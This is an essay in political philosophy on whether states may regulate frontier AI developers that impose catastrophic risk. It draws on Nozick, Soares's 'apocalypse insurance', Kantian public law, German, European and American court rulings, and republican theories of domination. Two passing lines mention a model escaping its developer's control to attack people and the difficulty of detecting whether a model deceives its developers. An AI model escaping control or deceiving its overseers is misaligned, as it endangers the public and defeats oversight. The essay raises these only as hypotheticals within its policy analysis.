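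On Nozick's view, a state that prohibits a developer's risky activity would sometimes owe the developer compensation. He imagines a person with epilepsy whom the law bars from driving. That person might never have hurt anyone, and life without a car is hard in a society built around cars, so the people made safer by the ban should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. But the neighbours of a factory need not compensate its owner for a ban on a dangerous manufacturing process. The owner loses the most profitable option but is no worse placed than other people, who also have to earn a living without endangering their neighbours.

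A frontier developer looks much more like the factory owner. A rule that blocks one model, or demands better security before its release, leaves the company with other products to sell. The company could object that it only publishes software, as thousands of firms do. Nozick accepts that people can describe almost any act as a normal one, so he bases the final version of his principle on whether the prohibition disadvantages someone compared with the normal situation. A company that can raise billions of dollars would struggle to show such a disadvantage.

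Stricter libertarians reject the whole approach. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, revives the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard's complaint that once fear of others' risky activities justifies force, "the sky is the limit". Nozick even lets a protector use force against procedures whose reliability is unknown. If that rule applied to technology, ignorance about a new model would be enough to justify stopping it. Warren would allow force only against an aggressive act that has begun, such as a robber forcing a door, and not against conduct that merely makes a violation more likely, such as known robbers meeting for pizza.

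Training a frontier model resembles neither of these. It is more like a hazardous experiment, and Warren concedes in a footnote that the idea of an aggressive act would not obviously cover dangerous science experiments or drunk driving. Some natural-rights theorists make an exception for imminent catastrophe, a question that Nozick deliberately left open. That exception would justify stopping a scientist about to press a button that destroys the world. It is much less clear whether it would justify stopping a company whose product has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster over several years, and most of the AI policy debate is about cases like the company's.

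### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposes "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer pays each person in advance for permission to put that person's life at risk. Ordinary liability insurance is useless against the end of the world, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim and so would sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares compares his proposal to charging airlines a tiny sum for the chance that a plane will fall on someone's house. If the activity is valuable and the risk small, both sides gain. If the developer cannot afford the price, going ahead would be a kind of theft, because the developer would keep any gains while imposing the losses on others.

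The sums become large very quickly. At $12 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody is worth $12 to each person, or $96 billion for a population of 8 billion. A rich developer might just manage that. At one in a thousand the bill is $96 trillion, not far short of what the world economy produces in a year. (Both figures apply an American valuation to everyone. Poorer people might accept less, which is convenient for the developer and not obviously fair.)

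It is hard to see who could set the price. Insurers work from records of past accidents, and there are none for a catastrophe that ends the world. Developers will tend to offer low estimates of the danger and their critics high ones. A betting market would not settle the matter, since nobody could collect winnings if the world ended. Some official body would have to set the price, and it could then tax any activity out of existence by declaring it dangerous. Warren similarly objects that Nozick's compensation presupposes a just price for something the parties never traded.

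Some people may refuse compensation, such as the rich, who have little use for more money. If each person can refuse, one refusal stops the project, as with Coase's hold-outs. If the developer may instead pay an official price and proceed regardless, it has forced the sale, and the argument no longer rests on consent. Nozick's theory has the same weakness. According to Warren, it implies that a fair offer of compensation prevents a rights violation even when the other party clearly refuses it.

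Soares does not expect any government to adopt the scheme. He uses it to show that someone who believes in property and free exchange can object to what the developers are doing without making an exception for AI. Since nobody can collect the premiums, he favours states jointly enforcing a halt to advanced AI development. The argument is most persuasive to people who already think the risk is high. If the risk were one in a billion, everyone would receive about a cent and the developer could continue.

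### Defence as a reason for the state

Ball is a classical liberal who regards the state as a necessity to tolerate, but he supports regulating catastrophic risk on grounds that do not require anyone to put a monetary value on a life. In the Hyperdimensional essay, he opposes measures including laws on algorithmic discrimination and pricing, most rules on business use, and any pause or ban on development. His exception for catastrophic risk rests partly on the economic argument about developers' assets and partly on the political argument that defending the country is among the main reasons for having a state. If criminals or foreign agents can use a model to disable hospitals, banks and power plants, the state already has a role that even a believer in minimal government should accept.

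Unlike the economic argument, the appeal to defence would let a government stop a developer from equipping the attackers even if the developer was rich enough to pay for $5 trillion of damage and so had efficient incentives. It also gives some support to the claim that the state *must* act, since a state that ignored such attacks would be failing at one of the few jobs libertarians assign to it.

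But it does not follow that the state should regulate developers. Defence is directed at attackers, and a developer is at most a careless supplier. A government could instead pursue the criminals and secure the hospitals' computers. To justify duties on developers, Ball needs the further premise that these measures would come too late or do too little. That is plausible for weapons that spread quickly, and it is the usual reason for controlling the sale of explosives as well as punishing bombers.

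The boundaries of the exception are uncertain too. Ball's definition covers extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing AI, and he is sceptical that a system might set out to kill everyone. An attack by a model that had escaped its developer's control, with nobody directing it, would fall outside his definition, although its victims would need defending just as much. He also does not say how much damage makes a crime a matter of defence. He wants the state's role to be narrow, partly because he fears that security agencies would otherwise take control of AI, and he would place private institutions between those agencies and the developers.

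### Independence and public law

In the MIT doctoral thesis *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) argued that Nozick's solution for risky acts is radically mistaken, and that its failure shows the limits of deriving what a just state may do by starting from a world without a state. Kant had similarly argued in 1797 that people without a state cannot settle the extent of their rights against each other, however decent they are.

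Arthur Ripstein reconstructs the argument in *Force and Freedom* (2009). Kant defines freedom as independence from being constrained by another person's choice, which differs from having many options or suffering little harm. If you open a better bakery next to mine, you may ruin me, but you do me no wrong because my body and property remain under my control. If you let yourself into my house while I am out, nap on sheets you brought and leave everything spotless, you harm nothing, but you still wrong me by using my house for your purposes without my permission. Independence is close to the republican idea of non-domination, which starts from one person's power over another.

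For Kant, force that prevents a violation of freedom is consistent with freedom. A law that stops a developer from imposing an impermissible risk therefore takes away nothing the developer was entitled to. This means a Kantian doesn't have to weigh the certain restriction on the developer against the uncertain harm to outsiders, as someone who counts interferences would. But the Kantian does have to determine which risks are impermissible, because the justification for the restriction depends on it.

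Kant's principle requires each person to have as much freedom as is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else, but it does not determine an acceptable annual failure rate for a reactor. Suppose two neighbours disagree in good faith about how close to the fence one of them may store fuel. If the owner of the fuel decides, the other lives with a risk the owner chose. If the neighbour decides, the owner's use of the land depends on how much risk the neighbour will tolerate. Either way, one of them is subject to the other's private judgment, even if that judgment is sensible. Only a public authority that acts for both of them, under a law that applies equally to both, can set the level of risk without subordinating one to the other.

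This is a reason for public standards even when developers behave well. A company that writes an excellent safety policy has still decided on its own how much danger everyone else will live with. California's SB 53 only partly addresses this complaint, because it lets companies decide how much risk is tolerable.

The Kantian argument may not require licensing or a regulator, because courts are also public authorities, and a judge who decides what counts as reasonable care in a lawsuit may be supplying the standard that Kant requires. But a ruling is of little use against an irreparable disaster unless it comes beforehand. The argument also gives more guidance on who should decide than on what they should decide. It would rule out a law that exposed one group to danger purely for another's benefit, but it leaves open a wide range of acceptable levels of risk. It is also hard to reconcile with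 lawmaking by a single state or country, because California's legislature does not represent the people in Kenya or Brazil whom the same model endangers.

Other philosophers hold that a risk can reduce freedom before anything goes wrong. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people takes away safe options they would otherwise have had. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker who happens to miss them all has still lost the option of crossing safely. Maria Paola Ferretti reaches a similar conclusion from a more empirical notion of freedom, the overall range of actions that nobody prevents a person from taking. The comparison is then between the options the rule removes from the developer and those the risk removes from outsiders. However, a trap that nobody steps on may only make an option less certain rather than remove it. Either way, a risk of death weighs heavily because death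 ends every option. Neither argument sets a threshold above which a risk becomes impermissible.

### How courts have set thresholds

Judges cannot leave the question open, because they have to decide the case. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the owner of a farm within a mile of a planned nuclear plant asked the German courts to revoke the plant's construction permit. The plant was a fast breeder, a reactor that runs on plutonium and can produce more of it. A lower court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology.

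The Constitutional Court agreed that only parliament could make the basic decision to permit nuclear power, because of its far-reaching effects on citizens, but found that parliament had done so in the Atomic Energy Act. It also upheld the Act's deliberately open standard, which required every necessary precaution in the light of existing science and technology. Under a weaker standard of "generally recognized technical rules", officials could have asked what most practitioners did, but the law would have lagged behind new methods. A "state of the art" standard would have dropped the need for general acceptance, and the Act went further still by referring to current scientific knowledge. The judges thought that rigid numerical rules would make people less safe, because the rules would go out of date.

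The Act let an agency license a plant even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. But the accepted probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower it had to be. The Federal Constitutional Court set the limit at "practical reason" and held that citizens must put up with the uncertainties beyond it, which no human knowledge can remove. It added that parliament might have to revisit its decision if new dangers came to light, and that judges should not replace the politicians' assessment with their own.

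As a standard for frontier AI, this would be far more demanding than the American state laws, which do not require a developer to match even its rivals' common practice. It is also stricter than the efficiency test, because "as low as possible" requires more than the efficient level of care. Its weakness is that it depends on scientific knowledge of what is possible. Nuclear engineers had that knowledge in 1978, but AI developers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is deceiving them.

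According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, the builders finished the reactor in 1985, but despite the win in court it never received an operating permit because the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear energy. The project ended in March 1991. When Germany later phased out nuclear power, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that part of the burden on nuclear companies was unreasonable, because the law stopped two of them from using up substantial amounts of electricity production that a 2002 settlement had allotted to them. This resembles Nozick's duty to the people whom a prohibition restrains, but the companies had a claim because they had relied on the state's earlier promise. A developer to whom no state has promised anything would find it harder to make a similar claim.

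The *Kalkar* ruling mostly concerned what the state may permit, but in *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights considered what it must prevent. Maşallah Öneryildiz lived in a slum beside a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. An official report warned of the dangers in 1991, and in 1993 methane exploded at the tip and set off a landslide of refuse. Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, a summary for law students, recounts that the landslide killed 39 people, including nine members of his family. The court found that Turkey had violated their right to life.

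In the judgment, the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life obliges states to protect people from any activity, "whether public or not", that may endanger life, and especially from dangerous industrial activities. Their first duty is to have a legal framework that effectively deters threats to life. For dangerous activities, the rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, compel those involved to take practical precautions, and provide a way of finding faults. The court also stressed the public's right to information. If officials fully understood a danger and failed to use their powers against it, the absence of any prosecution can violate the right to life even if the state pays damages.

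Turkey objected that, on this reasoning, merely living near an airport or a munitions factory could amount to a violation. The judges replied that the uncertainty of a risk affects how much responsibility the state bears but does not put the case outside the right to life. The risks from AI are much more uncertain. Officials in Istanbul had a report about a particular rubbish tip, whereas a government with only general warnings about future models has a weaker duty to take any specific step. It would still struggle to defend having no rules at all once it had good evidence of a lethal danger. The duty is also owed to people within each state's jurisdiction, and most frontier developers are in the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention.

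The rule in American constitutional law is nearly the opposite. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers in Wisconsin received repeated reports that a father was beating his son, Joshua. They recorded the boy's injuries but left him at home, and when he was four his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. His mother sued the county, and the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three. It held that the Due Process Clause, which forbids a state to deprive people of life or liberty without due process of law, limits what the state may do but does not guarantee anyone a minimum of safety. The main exception is for people the state has confined, such as prisoners, because it has taken away their ability to look after themselves.

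If the county owed Joshua no protection under this clause from a danger it knew about, a state can hardly owe its residents protection from a model that might one day help a stranger attack them. But the decision leaves legislatures free to protect people, and the Court noted that Wisconsin could make its officials liable by statute. In the United States, then, the claim that government *must* regulate frontier AI has to rest on political morality or ordinary legislation.

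The table applies each account to a developer that imposes a small risk of a catastrophe for which it could never pay.

| Account | Threshold for stopping or regulating the activity | Verdict on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict natural rights (Warren) | An aggressive act has begun | Probably no force yet, unless catastrophe is imminent |
| Nozick | A risk serious or feared enough to forbid, with no exact figure | The state may forbid it and probably owes the developer nothing |
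| Soares | The price that each exposed person would accept | Pay everyone in advance or stop |
| Ball | Misuse on a scale that engages national defence | The state may regulate narrowly, without pauses or bans |
| Ripstein's Kant | Whatever level public law sets equally for all | The developer may not set the level itself |
| Oberdiek and Ferretti | A loss of safe options, with no fixed level | Outsiders are already less free, which counts in favour of a rule |
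| *Kalkar* | Probability as low as possible, and lower for worse harms | Allowed only if the best available precautions leave a residual risk |
| *Öneryildiz* | A dangerous activity that may endanger life | The state must have effective rules |
| *DeShaney* | The state has confined the person at risk | The state may regulate but has no constitutional duty to do so |

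## Freedom as non-domination and the protection it requires

Most of these tests depend on what one party does to another, or on how likely it is to cause harm. Republican political theorists are more concerned with what that party could do if it chose. In ancient Rome a free person was someone without a master, so a slave was unfree however gently the master behaved. The historian Quentin Skinner and several philosophers revived this idea in the 1990s as a rival to freedom as non-interference.

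### The parts of the definition

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) writes that one agent dominates another in a particular choice to the extent that it can interfere with that choice more or less as it pleases, with little difficulty or danger to itself. This power counts as domination even if the agent never uses it, and even if it lasts only a few minutes, as a mugger's does. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person, A, as free in a choice to the extent that "no B has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it.

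The dominating agent may be a person or an organised group, such as a company or a state. A flood can reduce someone's options, but it dominates nobody because it has no will. Laws and customs do not dominate anyone in the strict sense either, though they can put one group at another's mercy. The agent must also know about its power. Pettit (2026) points out in *Domination and Subordination* that someone unaware of having the means to interfere is not yet able to use them.

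An agent interferes with people's choices if it removes an option, attaches a penalty to it, misleads them about it, or credibly threatens to do any of these things. A $500 fine for criticising the mayor interferes because people can no longer criticise the mayor without losing $500. An offer of $500 to keep quiet does not interfere if the critic can refuse it, because the original options remain.

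Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, the choices that people need to flourish in their own society. They include speaking, associating with others, moving house, making contracts and managing one's own affairs. Not every choice matters enough to support a political complaint. A host who can insist on a dress code has some power over the guests, but they are still free people.

The remaining part of the definition is that the power is uncontrolled, meaning that nothing besides its holder's own will limits its use. Early republican writing called such power "arbitrary", but Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that "uncontrolled" has since replaced that word. "Arbitrary" could wrongly suggest that a power dominates only when its holder uses it badly.

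### The kind master

Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of freedom as non-interference, compared a free choice to a set of open doors. All the doors must be open, even those a person does not want to use, because otherwise prisoners could free themselves by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit agrees but adds a doorkeeper who can close any door at will. If the doorkeeper leaves them all open, nobody interferes with the person, but the person gets through only because the doorkeeper allows it.

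A slave with a kind master is in the same position. The master may never give an order or refuse a request, so on Berlin's view the slave seems to be free. Republicans think this is plainly wrong, because everything the slave does depends on the master's continuing goodwill. The slave has good reason to flatter the master, and a theory on which people can become free through flattery is little better than one on which they can become free by enjoying prison. Pettit gives the modern example of an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to at election time, so that the worker speaks freely but only with the employer's permission.

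Interference can also occur without domination. Simpson describes a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over at once, this interferes with the drinker but does not dominate him, because the friend is acting on the drinker's own terms. The friend would dominate him by keeping the key purely out of concern for his health, regardless of what he had asked for.

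Republicans apply the same reasoning to law. A speed limit interferes with drivers, but it does not subject them to anyone's uncontrolled will if citizens control the state that imposes it. Jeremy Bentham, by contrast, held that every coercive law takes away some liberty. On the republican view, a safety rule could restrict an AI developer without dominating it if the public had enough control over those who made and enforced the rule.

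### How much protection is enough

Nobody can have complete protection against interference, so the theory needs a threshold for how much protection is enough. According to Pettit, free people have an adequate range of choices and adequate security in making them, both equal to everyone else's.

The range of protected choices should include every important choice that all citizens can make at the same time and still find worth making. Citizens cannot all be free to drive on whichever side of the road they like, and no one would enjoy being free to speak at any moment in a public meeting if everyone else were doing so too. Traffic laws and rules of debate replace these liberties with ones that everyone can use.

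Security means the choices remain available even if other people change their minds. If a man refrains from burning down his neighbour's house only because he likes the neighbour, the neighbour is not secure. The criminal law and the right to sue protect people in general, and family, workplace and consumer law protect those in weaker positions. Pettit also wants people to have powers of their own, such as the right to divorce or to form a union. Divorce protects people by letting them leave, and competition between companies might protect customers in a similar way. The state must also provide basic income, medical care, education and legal help, because hungry or homeless people may have to accept whatever terms others offer.

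The law does not have to provide all of this protection. Pettit accepts that people may need no protection against trivial penalties, and that fear of losing others' respect may keep the rich from using some of their powers. But law is still needed to define the liberties, and it can protect people who know nothing about it, much as antibodies make someone immune to a disease without their knowing it.

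Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" for deciding when people have enough protection. They have enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from anybody's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a timid person with secure rights passes and a defiant slave fails. Wanting someone's affection can also be a reason to defer to them, but it doesn't count under the test because it doesn't come from a power to interfere.

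Under this threshold, as under libertarian rights, one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss, because each person is supposed to have the status of a free citizen. Considerable inequality is still acceptable above the threshold. Some people can travel by private plane while others take the bus, provided that the difference in wealth does not give the rich power over everyone else's basic choices.

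The eyeball test does not specify a numerical level of protection. Suppose a violent man would get away with an assault one time in ten, and doubling the police budget would reduce this to one in twenty. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the original level of protection was adequate. Lovett and Pettit, who call the test "rough and ready", want the chance of preventing interference to be as high as possible whenever a powerful party turns hostile. That standard cannot determine the budget, since more police would nearly always help a little. The eyeball test therefore has to determine how much protection is enough, and this depends on what counts as a good reason for fear.

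Pettit leaves this to local standards, which creates a risk of circularity. Where everyone thinks it normal to defer to an employer, people may see nothing wrong with the employer's power. Lovett and Pettit refer to the most demanding local criteria, which helps only if someone in the society already has demanding criteria. The test is also easiest to apply to two people who might meet. Most people affected by a large company will never meet anyone who works there, so its power over them needs some other measure.

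Philosophers also cannot work out from the definition which laws would meet the threshold. In *On the Promotion of Liberty*, a reply to Jason Brennan and David Schmidtz, Pettit (2010) agreed that empirical research is needed to determine which guarantees governments should provide.

### Controlling the protector

A state strong enough to protect people from their employers and neighbours is also strong enough to dominate them. Republican theorists call private domination *dominium* and public domination *imperium*. Replacing the first with the second would not be worthwhile, so citizens need control over the state as well as its protection.

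Pettit describes three ways a state could dominate its citizens. It could prevent them from leaving, single out people it disliked, or impose whatever general laws it wanted. A constitutional right to leave would deal with the power to confine people. Stable, general laws and independent courts would make it harder to single people out. The power to choose the laws is harder to control, because citizens disagree about what the laws should be and a state cannot satisfy them all.

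Control by citizens therefore means an equal share in a system that constrains the government. Pettit thinks the system should let people choose their lawmakers in elections and challenge official decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. To do this, they need reliable information and the freedom to organise. The government should also have to work within entrenched rights and a separation of powers, and to justify its decisions by considerations that all sides accept as relevant. An official could justify the site of a new prison by its cost or its distance from the courts, but not by the fact that local residents vote for the opposition.

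The residents may still hate the prison. Under Pettit's "tough-luck test", they should have good reason to see the decision as bad luck and not as proof that the authorities are hostile or indifferent to them. The decision can pass even if an official disliked the residents, provided the proper procedure would have produced the same result.

Citizens do not have to elect every official. Pettit prefers appointment for courts, election authorities, statistics offices and the bodies that set interest rates, because elected officials would be tempted to please their supporters. These bodies need a clear task and must work openly and answer for what they do. An appointed AI safety regulator could be legitimate on the same terms, though existing governments may fall well short of them.

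It is doubtful that an equal share of influence amounts to control. Simpson objects that if a person's share is tiny, making everyone else's equally tiny does not help much. One voter among 100 million does not control a government the way the drinker controls the friend with the key. The republican has to rely on the weaker idea that officials cannot act as they please because the public as a whole can stop them. This protects individuals only if the public is willing to act when the victim is someone else.

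The arrangement also covers only members of a society. Pettit is mainly concerned with its adult, more or less permanent residents, and he deals separately with an international order that would protect whole peoples from one another. As with Kantian public law, people abroad would have no say over an American regulator.

### Whether only probability matters

*Social Power and Negative Freedom* (Carter, 2007) defends a much narrower idea of freedom, which Matthew Kramer shares. On this view, other people make someone unfree to do something only by making it impossible. If a neighbour builds a garden wall that nobody can climb, outsiders are unfree to enter the garden. If they can climb the wall with great effort, they are free to enter, and they remain free even if the neighbour opens a door and credibly threatens to kill anyone who uses it.

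Carter argues that threats and offers work the same way, by changing which option a person prefers. Offering a driver $10,000 not to park in a certain space will usually be more effective than threatening a $10 fine for parking there. If the fine took away the driver's freedom to park there, the offer would too, which few defenders of freedom as non-interference would accept.

The kind master's slave may still be less free than other people. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020) explains that Carter and Kramer consider what would happen if the slave stopped behaving submissively. The master would probably interfere, so the slave cannot be both disrespectful and left alone. According to Carter, domination makes people less free because it makes interference more likely. If he is right, the probability of interference explains the slave's reduced freedom without a separate idea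 of domination.

The disagreement becomes clearer if we split that probability in two:

chance of interference = chance that the agent wants to interfere × chance that it then succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slave's kind master has a 1% chance of turning hostile and would certainly get his way if he did. Suppose also that a bad-tempered neighbour has a 50% chance of wanting to interfere, but that the law would stop him 98% of the time. The overall chance of interference is 1% in both cases. Lovett and Pettit nevertheless regard the master as the greater threat to freedom, because only his own goodwill protects the slave. They take probability into account, but they want the chance that an attempt to interfere would succeed to be as low as possible, however small the chance that anyone will want to try. Pettit adds that people under another's power have two grounds for concern,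 the likelihood of interference and the power itself, and that the second remains even if interference is very unlikely.

Carter and Kramer could reply that the slave keeps the chance at 1% only by being submissive, and so has fewer options than the neighbour's potential victim. This probably explains what is wrong with most real masters, but it cannot explain what is wrong with a master so reliably kind that the slave could insult him every day without risk. Many people would still think that slave unfree, though they might instead think the slave free but wronged in some other way.

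This is partly a dispute about what "freedom" means. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) explains that he and Kramer had been attacking the republicans' definition, not their policies. But the dispute can affect policy. In the earlier case of a developer that spends enough on safety but could cut the budget tomorrow, someone who cared only about probability would object only if a cut was likely.

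Goldwater defends non-interference differently, by denying that kind masters leave their slaves alone. The law of slavery restricts slaves even when their masters do nothing, just as prison walls restrict a prisoner who sits still. This explains why the slaves of kind masters are unfree without calculating anyone's chances of interference. A law can also increase freedom overall by preventing more interference than it causes. But counting standing legal powers as actual interference brings the non-interference theory most of the way to the republican one.

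### Whether any group could be a master

If one kind master can dominate a slave, perhaps a group of kind people can do the same. Simpson imagines three kind masters, none of whom is strong enough to control the slave alone, though any two could do it together. The slave still depends on their goodwill and has reason to flatter them. Everyone is in a similar position, because some group of their neighbours could always overpower them, and even a king or a general could fall to a conspiracy. So if depending on other people's goodwill is domination, nobody is ever free.

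Republicans cannot simply answer that the state protects people from such groups, because the state must also be controlled, ultimately by a people ready to resist it. Most people have never organised a revolt, so their power consists in what they could do if they acted together. Simpson argues that this leaves republicans with a dilemma. If the mere ability to combine gives people real power, the people dominate each individual. If it does not, nobody controls the state, and the state dominates everyone.

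Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might combine do not always have the power to act together. They describe a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, and two of them may secretly want to. But neither knows what the other wants, and they have no agreed time or place to attack. Looking for an accomplice would be dangerous in a healthy society. They would have power over her as a pair only if they had shared knowledge of each other's willingness and an obvious plan, so that nothing but the lack of a shared wish held them back.

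Some groups meet these conditions. In the American South in the early 20th century, the white customers in a café might all know that if one of them ordered a Black customer to leave, the rest would help throw him out. They dominated him even if nobody said a word. For the same reason, the people can have power over a government if protesters know that others will support them and civic groups have plans for resistance. This does not mean they could also turn on a random citizen, because anyone who proposed it would probably meet with disapproval.

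Pettit has since refined this reply. Lifeguards can act together because they have prepared plans for certain emergencies, but this does not enable them to form any plan they like. Similarly, citizens have procedures for electing and challenging a government, but no procedure for persecuting a particular person. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that citizens could persecute someone indirectly, by ceasing to restrain the state. Pettit answers that having a plan for doing something does not give a group a plan for stopping. For example, drivers all keep to one side of the road, but they have no way of agreeing to abandon the rule together.

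These replies defeat the claim that nobody can ever be free, but Lovett and Pettit admit that people may reasonably fear a group that could easily organise itself, even though it does not yet dominate them. Simpson's slave may therefore have to flatter three masters who, strictly speaking, do not dominate him, and the need for flattery was part of the objection to the original kind master.

The replies also work better for a random citizen than for an unpopular minority. An election gives a majority a ready-made plan for harming a minority, since it can choose politicians who promise to do so. This risk is a good reason for the republican scheme's entrenched rights and independent courts, but those also need public support. Simpson concludes that freedom depends on civic virtue, the willingness of ordinary people to behave decently and defend one another. Pettit comes close to agreeing when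 he says that law cannot prevent domination unless citizens are brave and cooperative enough to use it.

### Inferiority instead of unfreedom

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. He thinks the real complaint is that the slave ranks below another person. In a reply presented at New York University in September 2026, Pettit sets out how this idea, subordination, differs from domination.

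Subordination can come from being under someone's power, having less influence than others, or receiving less respect without good reason. It requires a real relationship in which people respond to the inequality. For example, the stronger party might use or welcome the power, or the weaker might show fear or gratitude. The inequality is less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Only individuals can rank above other individuals. Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to call a citizen inferior to a state, though the citizen may be inferior to its officials.

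Pettit replies that words such as "master" and "servitude" refer to power, and that people under a master's power are likely to complain more about what the master can do to them than about their rank. He allows that slavery is wrong for many reasons, so both theories can appeal to it. His main argument is that if subordination were the only problem, legal reform would help but would not be strictly necessary. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Torvald could end her subordination by being entirely well disposed towards her, and Nora might end it by becoming defiant. It would also follow, rather unattractively, that the weak might be partly to blame for their own subordination.

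Pettit's argument about Torvald is too quick. On Kolodny's account, as Pettit reports it, gratitude for a powerful person's restraint can be enough for subordination. If Nora feels grateful to Torvald for not using his power, his good behaviour is not enough to end her subordination. She would also have to take that behaviour for granted. Still, this could happen without any change in the law, so Pettit is right that Kolodny's ideal gives weaker support to legal protection.

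The two theories also differ over companies. On Kolodny's view, a company cannot rank above a person, and its managers cannot subordinate someone with whom they have no relationship. A republican can object to the company's own power, even on behalf of people who have never heard of it. Non-domination is therefore more useful for thinking about outsiders, provided the company really has the power to interfere with them. Kolodny's view better explains complaints about unequal respect where nobody has such power.

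### When fear tracks a real power

For republicans, whether people are dominated does not depend on how they feel, so a slave is unfree even if contented, and a citizen who feels anxious may still be free. This creates a problem when fear is widespread but attacks are rare. Cécile Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024) considers young men from racial minorities who fear the police and women in London who avoid jogging at dusk. Critics might call their fear irrational, since an attack on any given evening is very unlikely.

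Laborde defines domination as subjection to a "robustly empowered will", meaning someone whose power over others has the lasting support of law and custom. Slavery is the clearest case. Even a kind master knows that, if he became cruel, other masters would help him or look away, and the courts would not punish him. A mugger in a well-governed city may sometimes succeed, but he cannot expect to find allies or avoid punishment, so Laborde denies that he dominates anyone. Lovett and Pettit disagree, because they think that a mugger briefly dominates a person he catches alone.

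Laborde calls the case between these "contingent domination". The law promises equal protection, but prejudice sometimes prevents people from getting it. A violent police officer may be able to count on colleagues to cover for him, depending on who is present and what they believe. It is therefore uncertain whether he has the power to attack with impunity, as well as whether he wants to. Laborde thinks people in this position are unfree in proportion to the chance that colleagues would cover for the officer.

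That chance is hard to measure. The average for the whole population understates the chance for a young Black man in a heavily policed district, and statisticians could divide the population into ever smaller groups without finding an obviously correct one. Laborde therefore starts with the judgement of the people at risk, who may know things that official figures leave out. For example, Black parents in the United States draw on generations of experience when they teach their children where to put their hands and how to speak if the police stop them.

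Sincere fear is not enough, because the evidence for it must be true and of a kind that people could in principle share. Laborde accepts that white people who believe that identity politics oppresses them may be mistaken, and that women may overestimate the danger from strangers compared with the danger at home. This requirement avoids one weakness of Nozick's argument from fear, because a frightening film would not make a harmless technology oppressive. But disputes about evidence remain. Laborde warns that privileged people may dismiss good testimony from a minority, while members of the minority may also be wrong, and she has no simple procedure for telling these cases apart.

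She also leaves aside domination by corporations and other collective bodies. Extending her account to a company would require evidence that it could harm people if it chose and that law or custom would let it do so with impunity, not just evidence that the public is frightened.

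## Whether exposing people to catastrophic risk dominates them

The master, the employer and the police officer in these examples could each harm a particular person on purpose. A frontier developer that releases a dangerous model usually wants to harm nobody, and most of the people it endangers are strangers to it. A republican can still object to the developer's power, but needs an argument that exposing people to danger is a way of interfering with them:

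1. A developer can decide alone to expose outsiders to a grave danger.
2. Exposing people to a grave danger interferes with their basic choices.
3. Outsiders do not control the developer's decision.
4. Anyone who can interfere with people's basic choices, and whom those people do not control, dominates them.
5. So the developer dominates outsiders, even if no harm ever follows.

Premise 4 restates the republican definition, so the dispute is mostly about the other three. American law largely supports the claim that developers decide alone, since even California requires no official approval before a release.

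Pettit's definition of interference gives some support to the claim that danger interferes with choice. Under his definition, interference includes replacing one of a person's options with a different one, for example by making some harm more likely if the person chooses it. People who now face a higher chance of being hit by a car when they walk to work have lost the option of walking there safely. Catastrophic risk is unusual because it attaches to every option. A threat makes one choice worse than the others and so steers people away from it. If a model might help someone spread a virus or shut down the power grid, staying at home may be no safer than going out, so the risk doesn't steer people toward either. Still, Pettit's definition does not require steering, and a risk that attaches to every option replaces them all with more dangerous ones.

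### The residents of Chandler

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, attacked self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, slashing tyres, throwing rocks and in some cases waving guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked "if we wanted to be part of their beta test". The boy was unhurt, but an experimental car in nearby Tempe killed a woman. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use the case to argue that imposing a risk can be wrong even if it never turns into harm, because it can be a form of domination. *Imposing Risks* (2018) had already argued that putting people at risk can dominate them in Pettit's sense, or exploit them by taking unfair advantage of their vulnerability.

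Maheshwari and Nyholm take two conditions for domination from Pettit's early work. The party imposing the risk must be able to do so at will, that is, whenever it likes and without any independent circumstance that makes the act legitimate. It must also be able to do so with impunity, without facing a significant penalty or difficulty or having to justify itself to the people at risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the companies in Arizona met both conditions. The companies had moved their tests there from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. The decision was also technical, which made it hard for residents to contest.

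According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, dominating risks involve power differences, dependency and arbitrariness. Their other main example concerns office cleaners in San Francisco in March 2020, whose employers sent them to clean rooms without telling them that people with the coronavirus had used them. The employers had more power, because the cleaners could not put them at a similar risk without losing their jobs. The cleaners were also dependent, because their safety depended on their employers' actions and they could not easily leave. A swimming coach also exposes a pupil to some danger, but a pupil who can easily find another coach may not depend on the first one enough for domination. Arbitrariness means that the people at risk do not control the power, and it comes in degrees. A company dominates people more if it can endanger more of their important options, and less if they have reliable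 safeguards.

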